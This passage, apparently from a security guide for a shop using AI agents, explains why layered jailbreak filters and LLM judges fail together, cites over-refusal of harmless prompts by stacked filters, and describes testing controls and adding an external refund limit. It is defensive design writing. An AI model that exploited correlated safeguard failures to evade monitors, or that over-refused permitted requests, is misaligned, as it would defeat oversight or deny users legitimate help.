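Engineers met this problem long before LLMs. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested programs that separate programmers had written to the same specification, in the hope that the programs would not share faults. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

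*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured the effect in defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful output it would normally refuse. Attacks on six layers working together succeeded in 57.3% of cases, compared with the 47.3% predicted from results for the separate layers. The difficulty of the harmful request explained 71% or 83% of the correlation between pairs of layers, depending on the method. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites measurements of this kind in which all 15 pairs were positively correlated, with values from 0.30 to 0.75. It also found the same pattern between LLM judges that approve or block agents' actions. The jailbreak measurements come from a single model, so the exact values may not apply to a shop's email filters.

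Using models from different companies is only a partial remedy. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) cites evidence that such models make correlated errors and that LLM judges favour their own output. According to the paper, it is still unresolved whether the layers of an agent system fail independently enough for defence in depth to give real assurance.

Extra filters also block more honest users. In the jailbreak study, all seven layers together refused 83% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, compared with the 60% predicted from the layers' separate results. Even three independent filters that each reject 5% of honest emails would together reject about 14% of them.

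The shop therefore gains more from combining different kinds of control than from adding another filter, because the refund limit works just as well when a false fact gets past every filter.

### Weak controls in a full table

A full table can look complete even if some of its controls do nothing. In the jailbreak study, four of the seven layers passed the model's response through unchanged for nearly every adversarial prompt. The researchers noticed only because they also ran the prompts against the model with no defences. The shop makes a similar comparison by switching off one control at a time in its test system. If the results don't change, the engineers either fix the control or delete it from the table.

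They also look for controls that appear in several rows. The refund service limits the damage from poisoned training data, injected emails, stolen tokens and false claims. A single mistake in its policy would weaken the protection against all four, although the table seems to show a separate control for each. The customer's login link is also shared, because the refund checks and the privacy controls both rely on the identity it establishes.

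The engineers can't make the refund service infallible, so they ask the payment company to enforce its own limit of $4,000 a day on refunds from the shop's account. The payment company runs different software on different computers, and no one at the shop can raise the limit without a phone call. The engineers test the limit by trying to refund $4,001 to a test account.
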